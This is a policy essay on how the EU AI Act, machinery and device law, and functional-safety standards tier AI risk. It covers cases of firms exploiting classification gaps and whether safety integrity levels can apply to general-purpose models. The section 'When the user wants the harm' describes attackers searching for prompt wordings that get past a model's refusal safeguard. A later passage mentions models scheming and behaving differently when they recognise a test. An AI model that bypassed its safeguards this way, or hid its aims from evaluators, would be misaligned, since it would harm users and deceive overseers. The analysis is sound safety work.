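A camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell performs a safety function, so engineers give it a SIL or a performance level. The hardware target for that level limits how often random faults may prevent the stop, but not how often the camera fails to recognise a person who is crouching or carrying a large box.

The AI Act's requirements were due to apply directly to high-risk systems of this kind, but the July 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B. The requirements will now apply through the Machinery Regulation, although the camera and its safety integrity level (SIL) are unchanged. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that manufacturers should not, in principle, need separate assessments for the AI and the complete machine.

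The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the Commission's additional AI requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's duties for products would have started on that August date, so the move delays protection only if the Commission is late. In that case, the camera could be high-risk without any AI-specific duties, although the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements would still apply.

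An article in Social Europe objects to the move because AI increasingly does work that mechanical guards or human judgement once did, and workers can die if it fails. It also calls for people to be able to trace failures and oversee the AI. The Commission must carry over the Act's requirements on logs and human oversight, which partly answers this concern. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but adds that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

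### Stroke software

The AI Act's requirements for stroke software depend on the software's device class under Rule 11 and on whether Annex I lists medical device law in Section A or Section B. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI-based devices need assessment by a notified body, so only a narrow group, such as certain class I devices, may fall outside the high-risk category.

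The pending reform of device law could change both. The hospital's stroke software would probably stay high-risk, because both readings of the draft Rule 11, and even COCIR's alternative, keep it above class I. An AI app for managing seasonal allergies is more likely to change status. If the final rule follows the matrix, the app could move from class IIa to class I and would then no longer be high-risk as a medical device, even if its code had not changed.

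Moving device law to Section B would affect many more products. The European Union left devices in Section A in the 2026 amendments, but the Commission's proposal for device law would move them to Section B. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, opposes the move, arguing that the AI Act already allows for simplification and that legislation should be stable. Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that the Parliament's earlier attempt to move devices would let medical AI keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk duties.

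MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* replies that the move would keep the safety checks but place them within device law. For example, the maker of an AI that looks for cancer in tissue samples must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale. The paper argues that a separate assessment of the AI would duplicate that work without making patients safer. This is a good argument where the danger is a missed cancer, but it is less convincing for transparency, which RAPS lists among the AI Act's particular concerns.

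*Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, supports the move but warns that some devices could still be high-risk under Annex III. Stroke software might be, if it counts as triaging emergency patients. The Act limits its duties in Section B only for systems that are high-risk because of product law, so an authority could argue that the full duties still apply to a use listed in Annex III. The amendments specify which assessment procedure applies if a system is in both Section A and Annex III, but that provision doesn't mention Section B. Unless legislators settle the point, the two routes could conflict, with one imposing few duties on the same software and the other imposing all of them.

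### CV screening

A CV-screening tool has no SIL, ASIL or device class because a wrongful rejection doesn't physically injure anyone. Only the AI Act has a tier for this harm, so the schemes don't conflict.

But that tier includes tools with very different effects. Suppose one program ranks 30 applicants for a bakery, another ranks two million for a supermarket chain, and each wrongly rejects 5% of them. The bakery's program would wrongly reject one or two people and the supermarket's 100,000, yet both are high-risk and neither needs to be assessed by a notified body. Each SIL covers a factor of ten, so this difference would be wider than all four SILs together.

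The provider of the supermarket's program must still manage the risks it identifies. A careful provider would test much more thoroughly, but the Act has no higher tier that would require it to.

### Fine grades for injury, one tier for rights

Engineers can choose between four SILs, four ASILs or five performance levels for physical injury, but none of these scales has a level for discrimination or loss of privacy. The AI Act covers those harms but has only one high-risk tier below its banned practices.

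The lack of grades matters less for products than for the uses in Annex III. The European Commission says that the Act doesn't change a product's risk profile and builds on the classification in product law. The robot camera therefore still has its SIL, and the stroke software still has its device class. Recruitment, exam scoring and lending have no equivalent classification. Providers of these systems know that a system is high-risk, but not whether it needs ten times as much evidence as another high-risk system.

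Adding more risk tiers for harm to rights would require a way to rank those harms. Gasiola and colleagues' suggested ranking, from low to very high, would be a start, but someone would still have to decide whether wrongly losing a job opportunity is worse than wrongly losing a loan. The car industry could use an existing medical scale of injuries for ISO 26262, but regulators have no comparable agreed scale for harm to rights.

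## How firms can exploit the gaps, and the evidence that they do

A company that can't tell whether its product belongs in a higher or a lower tier still has to choose one, and the lower tier is cheaper. The company exploits the gap if four conditions hold:

- The boundary leaves room for more than one answer.
- The company chooses the lower tier although it knows that the higher one is plausible.
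- Its duties shrink as a result.
- The risk to other people doesn't shrink.

Exploitation in this sense may be legal, and a company can do it openly. It differs from an honest error, such as when a small firm that has never heard of Annex III sells an exam-marking tool as unregulated software. It also differs from a redesign that makes the product safer. A boiler maker may escape the AI Act's high-risk duties by adding a reliable carbon monoxide cut-off, but the cut-off also protects the people in the house.

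The definition applies whether or not the higher tier was the right one. If a law requires too much of a harmless product, a company that picks the lower tier can meet all four conditions without hurting anyone.

Some redesigns move a system into a different risk class without clearly changing its risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, software that infers emotions from how a person types uses biometric data, but software that analyses an article's text to determine its tone does not. A company that wants to know which customers are angry might therefore switch from measuring their typing rhythm to analysing their words, and argue that its software is no longer high-risk emotion recognition. Whether this is exploitation depends on whether the new method intrudes less on the customers.

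Other schemes also give companies discretion. A plant operator can lower the required SIL by tolerating more accidents, a carmaker can split a requirement between two parts and develop each to a lower ASIL, and AI developers can rewrite their own capability thresholds.

### Wording the intended purpose

The AI Act classifies many systems by the purpose their provider states. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that can summarise reports, draft letters and rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the company forbids it in its terms of service.

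According to the European Commission, that line isn't enough if the company's examples or marketing promote the forbidden use, for instance in an advert that shows a manager comparing CVs. If the company presents the assistant as suitable for a wide range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones, its intended purpose includes them, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and the same in all the company's materials.

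This would stop the simplest version of the trick, but not a company that removes recruitment from every advert and manual while knowing that many customers will use the assistant for it anyway. The Act calls such use "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition is outside the intended purpose. A customer that changes the assistant's purpose to recruitment takes on the provider's duties, but a bakery with 30 applicants is much less able to test the software than the company that built it.

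Providers can also choose whom their system is meant to assess. Credit-scoring software is high-risk if it scores people, but not if it scores only companies. The European Commission says that when a company's owner backs a loan to the company, assessing the owner's creditworthiness doesn't count as the high-risk use, because the company is the main beneficiary. The owner of a small firm could still lose their livelihood because of a wrong score. A provider could sell software as a business-lending tool even if it were used mostly to assess owners' personal finances.

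### Claiming an exception

Annex III also covers software that helps authorities decide who receives public benefits. A tool that sends back incomplete forms performs a narrow procedural task, so its provider can claim an exception under Article 6(3). In the European Commission's view, a tool that labels evidence as "useful" or "less useful", or scores each claim, does more than that, so its provider can't claim the exception for narrow procedural tasks.

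A provider could try to disguise a tool that judges evidence as one that performs a procedural check. It might use the labels "complete" and "incomplete", and have the software treat a doubtful-looking medical certificate as missing. The description would sound procedural, so an authority would have to test the tool to find out that it was judging evidence.

The Commission doesn't ask the provider to estimate the risk separately, so a system that meets one of the four conditions and does no profiling may count as posing no significant risk even though some risk remains. To limit the harm this could cause, the Commission interprets the conditions narrowly. For instance, software that changes anyone's legal or economic position doesn't count as "improving" a finished decision.

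A tool that looks for unusual hiring decisions might qualify for an exception, but not if it finds them by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. That would be profiling the recruiters, which rules out the exception even if the tool never assesses an applicant.

### Choosing what to count

Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of risk suits the company. The simplest way is to choose a convenient event to count.

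Suppose a chatbot gives advice that leads to a serious injury once in every ten million conversations, and people have a billion conversations with it each year:

Expected injuries a year = 1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100

If 50 million people each have 20 of these conversations, the company could describe the risk in several ways:

| What the company counts | Result |
|---|---|
| One conversation | A 1 in 10 million chance of injury |
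| One user over a year | A 1 in 500,000 chance of injury |
| A country with 1% of the conversations | One expected injury a year |
| All conversations over a year | 100 expected injuries a year |

All four rows are correct. The rate per conversation is useful for checking whether a new version of the chatbot is safer than the last one. But a company that reported only this rate would make the risk look negligible. A regulator deciding whether to supervise the chatbot would want to know about the 100 injuries.

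Small harms can disappear in the same way. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. The harm from any one post looks trivial, but a user may see thousands of them.

A company can also benefit from knowing little. Suppose it reviews 10,000 conversations and finds no injury. An estimate based strictly on observed frequencies would put the probability of injury at zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that such estimates give companies a reason to collect less data. At the true rate, the company would expect only 0.001 injuries in its sample, so finding none proves very little. The 95% upper limit on the probability is about 3/10,000, which would allow 300,000 injuries in a billion conversations. The company could report zero, 300,000 or something in between, depending on how cautious it wanted to be.

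Gasiola and colleagues think a low probability of harm counts towards the exception in Article 6(3). If it does, underestimating that probability would help a provider claim the exception. The Commission looks only at the article's four conditions, so an underestimate would not help under its reading. Estimates would still matter for the bans that depend on how likely harm is, and for how much a high-risk provider does to reduce each risk.

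Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. For the chatbot, the company would have to report both the rate per conversation and the yearly total. Their argument is about incentives, and they don't document a company that has exploited the choice of interpretation.

### Pilots' reactions and the Boeing 737 MAX

A company can also lower a rating by assuming that people will react well. Under ISO 26262, a potentially fatal event can be rated two levels lower if the company judges that at least 99% of drivers could avoid a crash, rather than fewer than 90%. The rating depends on a prediction of how people will behave, so a company can lower it without falsifying a measurement.

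The best-documented case is Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft had flight control software called MCAS that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings activated it repeatedly before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

US aviation authorities grade system failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement that MCAS would cause, but not the sensor fault that might trigger it, so the test pilots didn't face the other warnings that such a fault sets off. The crews of the two aircraft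 that crashed faced several alarms at once and did not react as Boeing had assumed.

US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic outcome. Boeing therefore could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor if it had rated unintended activation as catastrophic.

Boeing may have believed its own assumptions, which it based partly on official guidance. The Safety Board addressed its recommendations to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not to Boeing. But investigators for the US House of Representatives' transport committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation, and had considered the result catastrophic. They also found notes from a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that emphasising that MCAS was a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. The notes included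 a recommendation to treat MCAS as an addition to an existing system.

In 2021 Boeing admitted to US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The deception concerned how much training airline pilots would need. Prosecutors charged one of the two men, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's admission is strong evidence that its employees considered what duties would follow from how they described the software. It is weaker evidence that anyone chose the hazard rating while believing it was too low, so the rating could have been an honest mistake.

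### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP, an American company, sells a fitness band. The band's Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow patterns during sleep, after a one-time calibration with an ordinary cuff. WHOOP sold it as a wellness feature, without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

US law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. In FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, the agency rejected WHOOP's claim that this exclusion applied. It gave several reasons:

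- Measuring blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the label on the product.
- WHOOP listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights".
- The app showed each reading on a green, yellow and orange scale that indicated a target range.
- Some people were using it to monitor their high blood pressure despite WHOOP's disclaimers.

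The FDA's legal test gives a company less control than a definition based only on the company's own documents, because the agency can also infer intended use from a product's design and distribution. The agency also said that if the band gave falsely low readings to someone with high blood pressure, that person might delay treatment and have a stroke or heart attack.

WHOOP replied that the feature helps people understand how their bodies respond to daily life and does not diagnose any condition. The company said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and validated the results against clinical readings. It pointed out that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. WHOOP's *We Stand by Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* adds that the app tells members not to use the readings for medical decisions. A month after the warning, Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to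 Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that the company would not disable the feature.

WHOOP's choice was clearly deliberate. FDA officials had told it twice in May 2025 that they considered the feature a device, and it already knew how to obtain clearance, having done so for its heart-rhythm feature. But it was open about its position. It met the agency, explained its reasoning in writing and then argued its case in public. It also had some reason to think the boundary was unclear. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025), a commentary for an FDA law blog, calls the agency's approach "aggressive" in its title. It notes that less than a month before the letter, the US health secretary had told Congress that he would like all Americans to use wearable products, and had named WHOOP among them.

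The "medical-grade" wording is the best evidence of exploitation in this case. A company that tells customers its product is good enough for medicine, but tells the regulator it isn't medical, gets the commercial benefit of the higher tier without the duties that come with it.

### The boundary moves

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its policy on wellness products. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a non-invasive product that estimates blood pressure can count as a wellness product if its maker intends it only for wellness. The maker must not present it as a substitute for a cleared device, name specific diseases, give diagnostic thresholds or claim that it is "medical grade". If the readings resemble those that doctors use, the maker must validate them, although its own testing can be enough.

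*FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), by the American law firm Covington, correctly concludes that the agency departed from its earlier position on blood pressure. In 2025 the FDA had written that estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function", and that WHOOP's feature would not have qualified even with a pure wellness purpose. An FDA official told companies in a webinar that the policy's "basic tenets" had not changed and that the agency had only added clarity. That is true only of the general structure, which still requires a wellness purpose and a low risk.

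WHOOP then changed the feature and its labelling. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, FDA said it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for the modified version, citing both the changes and the new policy. FDA did not describe the changes or say that the feature was no longer a device.

The outcome makes the case harder to judge, because it can be read either as WHOOP selling an uncleared device until the rules became more lenient or as the FDA correcting its 2025 decision to put a low-risk feature in too high a tier. Whether the case meets the fourth condition for exploitation, that the risk doesn't shrink, depends on how often the band gives falsely low readings and how many people rely on them. The two letters contain no figures on either.

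Under the new policy, a wellness product may suggest that the wearer see a health professional, but it can't call the reading abnormal or name a disease. A maker that wants the lower tier may therefore have to tell a person with dangerously high readings less than it could. This restriction makes sense if the readings are unreliable, because a false diagnosis could also cause harm, but if they are accurate, the wearer loses a useful warning.

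More disputes like the one over blood pressure are likely. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* identifies wellness chatbots as another area where the rules had become less clear, and describes the 2026 revision as only a partial answer. A chatbot that discusses sleep, stress and low mood could come close to treating depression without using the word.

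### How common exploitation is

Two cases can't show how often firms exploit these gaps. They are also unusual, because one involved two fatal crashes and the other involved a company that argued with its regulator in public. A company that quietly chose a lower tier and had no accident would be much harder to find.

Article 6 of the AI Act has no enforcement record yet because its classification rules for Annex III don't apply until December 2027. An older study gives some idea of how much room for interpretation the Act's first drafts left. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and could not clearly classify the other 40%.

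Those results are now mainly of historical interest. The study predates the final wording of Article 6(3), the Commission's draft guidelines and the 2026 amendments, all of which could change the unclear share. It also measured uncertainty rather than behaviour, so the 40% could have included companies looking for an excuse, companies ready to do the extra work and companies that didn't know.

Some companies do more than their own figures require, as happened in most of the petrol tank studies that recommended SIL 2. Those companies knew that the regulator would read their studies, so they may have been more careful than usual. This suggests that scrutiny matters, but the studies don't show how the companies would have behaved without it.

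### Rules against misclassification

The European Commission's draft guidelines address several of these routes. Under them, a provider can't escape the high-risk category by splitting a recruitment tool into harmless-looking modules, or by choosing self-assessment where product law offers it. The Commission says the choice of assessment procedure affects how a provider proves compliance but doesn't change the risk class.

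A provider that claims an exception under Article 6(3) must explain in writing why its system falls under Annex III, which condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile people. The European Commission also encourages customers to check the EU database before they buy an exempt system. The written assessment should make it harder to pass off a deliberate choice as an oversight, because the provider must acknowledge that its system would be high-risk without the exception. But the assessment doesn't help when a provider describes its system's purpose so that Annex III never seems to apply, because that provider has no exception to document.

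Under Article 80 of the Act, national authorities can evaluate a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, and can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. They can also fine the provider under Article 99 if they find that it misclassified the system to avoid those requirements. That finding would require evidence of the provider's purpose, which was the hardest thing to establish about Boeing's hazard rating. An internal message about avoiding certification work would help, but a careful company might not write one.

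Article 99 caps fines for most breaches of a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A small company with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000. If complying with the high-risk requirements would cost it €400,000, the fine alone wouldn't make misclassification unprofitable, even if the authorities were certain to discover it. The order to comply matters more here, because the company would have to pay the €400,000 as well as the fine, but it would pay neither if nobody examined the system.

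### Industry's case that the rules classify too much

Companies complain about the opposite problem, that unclear and overlapping rules put products in too high a tier and make firms prove the same thing twice. The EU's evaluation of its device law partly supports them, finding that medical software was sometimes classed higher than necessary. When rules are unclear, cautious companies can place their own systems in too high a tier. If every company in appliedAI's study had treated its unclear systems as high-risk, the share of high-risk systems would have risen from 18% to 58%.

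The European Commission's narrow reading of the exceptions could add to this. But the Commission expects most AI in washing machines, refrigerators and televisions to stay outside the high-risk category, because a failure would usually cause only inconvenience.

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a trade association for the digital industry, says that moving machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, because the company will no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and machinery law. DIGITALEUROPE regrets that medical device makers, 95% of which it says are small or medium-sized, did not get the same relief.

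The €600,000 figure is based on a 2025 report for the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture capital firm. Both have an interest in lighter rules. The figure is also a maximum ("up to"), so it doesn't show what most companies would save. DIGITALEUROPE also cites a projection that the Act would reduce AI investment by nearly 20%. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published that projection in July 2021, three years before the final Act, so it doesn't reflect the later changes to the high-risk category or the 2026 amendments.

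Duplicate requirements can still cost manufacturers money even if these figures are too high, and giving two authorities the same test results in different formats does not make a product safer. The dispute is over which requirements are duplicates. A test of whether a robot's camera detects a crouching worker might satisfy both machinery law and the AI Act, but a machinery assessment may not check whether the camera records workers unnecessarily.

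Removing requirements that truly duplicate each other would also give companies less reason to exploit the gaps. If high-risk status costs a company €600,000 and half of that pays for repeated paperwork, cutting the repetition halves what the company could save by choosing the lower tier, without reducing anyone's protection.

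## Whether integrity levels can be applied to general-purpose models

Companies that develop general-purpose models each define their own tiers. Engineers already share a scale, and it would be convenient if a model could simply be SIL 2 or SIL 3. The argument that it can't goes like this:

1. An integrity level needs a defined function, because it states how reliably something does a particular job.
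2. It needs a defined environment, because the same equipment fails more often in some conditions than in others.
3. It needs a recognisable failure, because otherwise nobody can count failures.
4. It needs a failure rate that someone can estimate.
5. A general-purpose model has none of these before someone builds it into a product.

A general-purpose model therefore can't have an integrity level. A separate objection is that some harm comes from a model doing exactly what a malicious user wants, which doesn't look like a failure.

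Safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to safety functions rather than individual components, so a general-purpose model can't have a SIL, and neither can a valve. It is more useful to ask whether a function that relies on a general-purpose model can have one.

### A bounded use

Suppose a petrol depot uses a language model to read the notes that staff write after each shift. If a note reports a faulty level gauge, the model blocks the next delivery.

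This use has a defined function, blocking deliveries, so the depot can find a SIL for it with the ordinary methods. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that engineers determine a SIL by treating the control system as a black box and asking what happens if it behaves wrongly. The required SIL is therefore the same whether the box contains relays or a neural network. Braband and Schäbe expect a nursing robot that gives out medicine to need a SIL, but normally not an assistance system that a person can always overrule. The depot couldn't find a SIL for "answering questions helpfully", because no particular accident follows when a model does that badly.

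The depot can also define the environment by accepting only notes from its own staff, in one language and below a certain length. These limits are hard to maintain because staff and gauges change. The depot would need to monitor the notes and block deliveries by default when a note looks unusual.

Failures are hard to recognise in machine learning in general. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, explains that the choice of training data replaces a formal specification, so testers have no individual requirements to check. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report in full. Engineers at the depot can write the missing requirement themselves by defining a failure as a delivery that goes ahead even though a note reports a faulty gauge. They would still need a rule for ambiguous notes such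 as "gauge seemed slow today".

Braband and Schäbe propose treating an AI system's wrong outputs as random failures and allotting them part of the function's allowed failure rate. This departs from IEC 61508, which doesn't quantify software faults. Suppose the depot's function needs SIL 2, so it may fail at most once in 100 demands. If the valve and wiring account for 0.004 of that 0.01, the model can miss at most six relevant notes in 1,000 (0.006). About 500 realistic test notes without a miss would support that figure.

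So all four requirements can be met for a narrow use, at least at the lower levels. The SIL would apply to the depot's whole function, not to the model. Another depot with different notes would have to repeat the tests, and the first depot would have to repeat them if its supplier updated the model.

### Three million trials

The rule that gave 15,000 simulated overfills for the petrol tank comes from a short calculation. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

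n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Checking time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

The last figure is roughly 150 years of full-time work for one person. A test that allows one failure needs more trials, about 4.7 million. A model with a true failure rate of one in ten million, a tenth of the claimed rate, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million trials.

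Automatic checking is much cheaper, but the checker can make mistakes. If it misses half of all failures, the tester needs six million trials instead of three million.

Past use could serve as the trials instead. Most products have too short a record of use, but a chatbot with a billion conversations a year could provide enough trials. However, the developer lacks a reliable way to know which conversations went wrong, because users may not notice or report a failure.

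The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are in a language that the testers left out, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of them. Those failures alone produce an overall failure rate of one in 100,000, ten times the claimed limit, even if the model passed all three million trials. The depot can take its test notes from its own archive, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to guess what people will ask, including people who haven't yet found a use for it.

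### When the user wants the harm

If someone asks a model how to make a poisonous gas and it gives accurate instructions, the model has done what the user asked. A developer can define refusing such requests as a safety function and then count each harmful answer as a failure.

A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how often a safeguard will fail under attack, because attackers search for wording that gets past it. If one wording in a million works, an attacker who uses software to try a million random wordings has a 63% chance of finding one. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so they may need far fewer attempts. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it and share it, and the safeguard may then fail nearly every time.

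TR 5469 discusses inputs crafted to make a model compute the wrong answer while the software runs normally, and the Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that existing standards for non-AI systems are not sufficient against such inputs. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508's third edition requires engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but leaves the detailed requirements to security standards. A SIL under that edition would therefore not measure how well a model resists a determined attacker. Testers can usefully measure how much skilled effort it takes to defeat a safeguard, but that measurement isn't a probability of failure.

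Misuse is the strongest reason not to use SILs for general-purpose models. Restricting a model to one task helps with the first four premises, but it helps with misuse only if the restriction also keeps attackers out or leaves them nothing worth stealing.

### What IEC 61508 advises about AI

The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its software techniques and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Braband and Schäbe explain that this entry concerns only AI that responds to a fault in the control system, though engineers sometimes take it as advice against all AI at those levels. If the depot's level sensor broke, for example, a fault-correcting AI might estimate the petrol level from other readings and keep operating. An AI whose normal job is to read shift notes isn't correcting a fault, so the entry doesn't apply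 to it.

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) nevertheless concludes that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. The entry's wording doesn't support that, but the reasons the paper finds behind the entry apply more widely. AI may make it harder to show that software is simple, predictable, testable and free of design faults. All of these are hard to show for a large neural network, whatever it is used for.

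On the Copenhagen Metro, the functions that keep trains on safe routes and control their speed are SIL 4, and door management is SIL 3. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track, because these need a higher SIL.

### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 sorts AI in two ways. The technology class depends on whether engineers know how to justify the technology:

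- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III covers AI for which no such methods are known.

Different parts of one system can be in different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

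The usage level depends on what the AI does. The examples here apply the levels to the depot:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Blocks a delivery after reading a note |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | Reports that a sensor may need servicing |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Helps to write the shutdown program |
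| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | Helps to write a program that displays sensor faults |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Schedules deliveries, which changes how often the tank is nearly full |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Answers staff questions on a separate computer |

According to the report, there is no known adequate set of methods for Class III at any level from A1 to C. If the depot's language model is in Class III, passing 500 trials would not be enough, because the depot would have evidence of a failure rate but no accepted way to justify the rest of the design.

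An engineer can often avoid the problem by assigning the SIL to a conventional safeguard. The sensor and valve that stop the tank from overflowing can meet their SIL whatever the model does, and the model then drops to level C or D. The table treats Class III as unsolved even at level C, which seems too strict if engineers have designed the safeguard for the highest demand rate the model could cause.

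This approach requires a simple device that can detect the danger. A float can detect rising petrol, but no comparable device can detect bad medical advice or a persuasive lie. Recognising those may take as much understanding as the model has, so the safeguard would probably be another AI with the same difficulties.

KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, criticised TR 5469's levels in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* (2022) for ignoring the actual risk of the whole system. An AI that protects a worker's finger and one that protects a town can both be at level A1. This criticism would be decisive if anyone used the levels as risk tiers, but it matters less if the safety integrity level (SIL) accounts for the danger and TR 5469 only helps engineers decide which methods they can use.

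### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

IEC's third edition will bring these classes into the standard. The 2025 draft of Part 1 applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. That provision doesn't mention Class III. Under a note in the draft, the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. The processors that run a language model could therefore count towards a SIL even if nobody can justify the model itself.

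The draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear. IEC lists all three classes in the draft's scope, without the condition that Part 1 places on Class II. If the final text keeps this wording, a developer with a Class III model could argue that Part 3 covers it, but Part 1 would give that argument little support.

Neither draft assigns a SIL to AI software by itself. Part 1 can apply to a component of a safety function, but it doesn't give that component a final SIL. The new edition also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the "systematic capability" its parts achieve, which concerns how well their developers have avoided and controlled design faults. A model's developer might one day claim a systematic capability and let the depot work out the SIL. The developer would need accepted methods for avoiding faults in a trained model, which Class III lacks.

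Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC still lists it as in development. Part 3 is also in development and, according to IEC, will have a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems. The 61508 Association, an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date on its *Standards Development* page.

TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* dates the start of the Part 1 project to May 2024. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around an AI system, and AI that helps develop safety functions. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The new edition of IEC 61508 could therefore appear before the specification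 it needs for Class II is complete.

The specification may also affect AI whose safety role is too minor for a SIL. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) describes the direction of the work shortly before a meeting of the drafting group. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, acknowledges that some people oppose strong rules below SIL 1, but thinks developers at that level should still manage their requirements and prove that their concept works. Kindermann also expects that engineers may one day have to defend a decision not to use AI if it would have prevented an accident.

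### Proposals for AI integrity levels

Lohn compared AI with integrity levels in 2020. The best image classifiers of the time left the right answer out of their top five guesses for more than one in 100 images, which is in the SIL 1 range if each image counts as a demand. Those error rates are now out of date. Lohn also found that performance fell gradually as images became less like the training data, and argued that developers should test on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. That argument still holds, because a failure rate measured on familiar inputs can't support a SIL in an environment where unfamiliar ones keep appearing.

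Lohn considered licensing AI as an operator instead, much as a driver passes an exam, gains experience under supervision and can later lose the licence. This would suit a general-purpose model better in one way, because a driving licence doesn't depend on a full specification of every road. But every copy of a model can have the same fault, whereas human drivers differ and so don't all make the same mistake. Lohn thought the idea was promising but not a near-term solution.

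The standards that followed mostly extended existing levels to AI instead of creating new ones. ISO/PAS 8800 did this for cars, and TR 5469 and TS 22440 do it for functional safety in general.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that, for the most capable models, the levels that companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind set for themselves could be a counterpart to SILs. They propose developing industry standards for the individual hazards behind those levels, similar to ISO 26262 for cars. They doubt that many of the quantitative methods will transfer, because these models' behaviour is so uncertain.

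A SIL grades a safeguard, while a company's capability level mostly grades the danger. The nearest equivalent to a SIL would therefore be a target for the safeguards that the capability level requires, such as the maximum share of harmful requests they may let through.

Feakins and colleagues give an example that comes close to applying an integrity level to a model. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a training method that cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold reduction is the minimum that a SIL 1 function provides. But these percentages come from tests, and a model, unlike a valve, may recognise a test and behave differently in real use.

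## What a coherent tiering for general-purpose models would need

Engineers could give the petrol depot's shutdown function a SIL because they knew its job, its surroundings and what counted as a failure. Tiers for a general-purpose model have to work without those facts. They should still give the same answer whoever applies them, and a developer shouldn't be able to reach a lower tier just by describing the model differently. That would take:

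1. a common unit of harm
2. separate ratings for what a model can do, who can get it and what they use it for
3. a stated rule for combining those ratings
4. a stated level of unacceptable risk
5. tests that an outsider can repeat
6. triggers for classifying the model again
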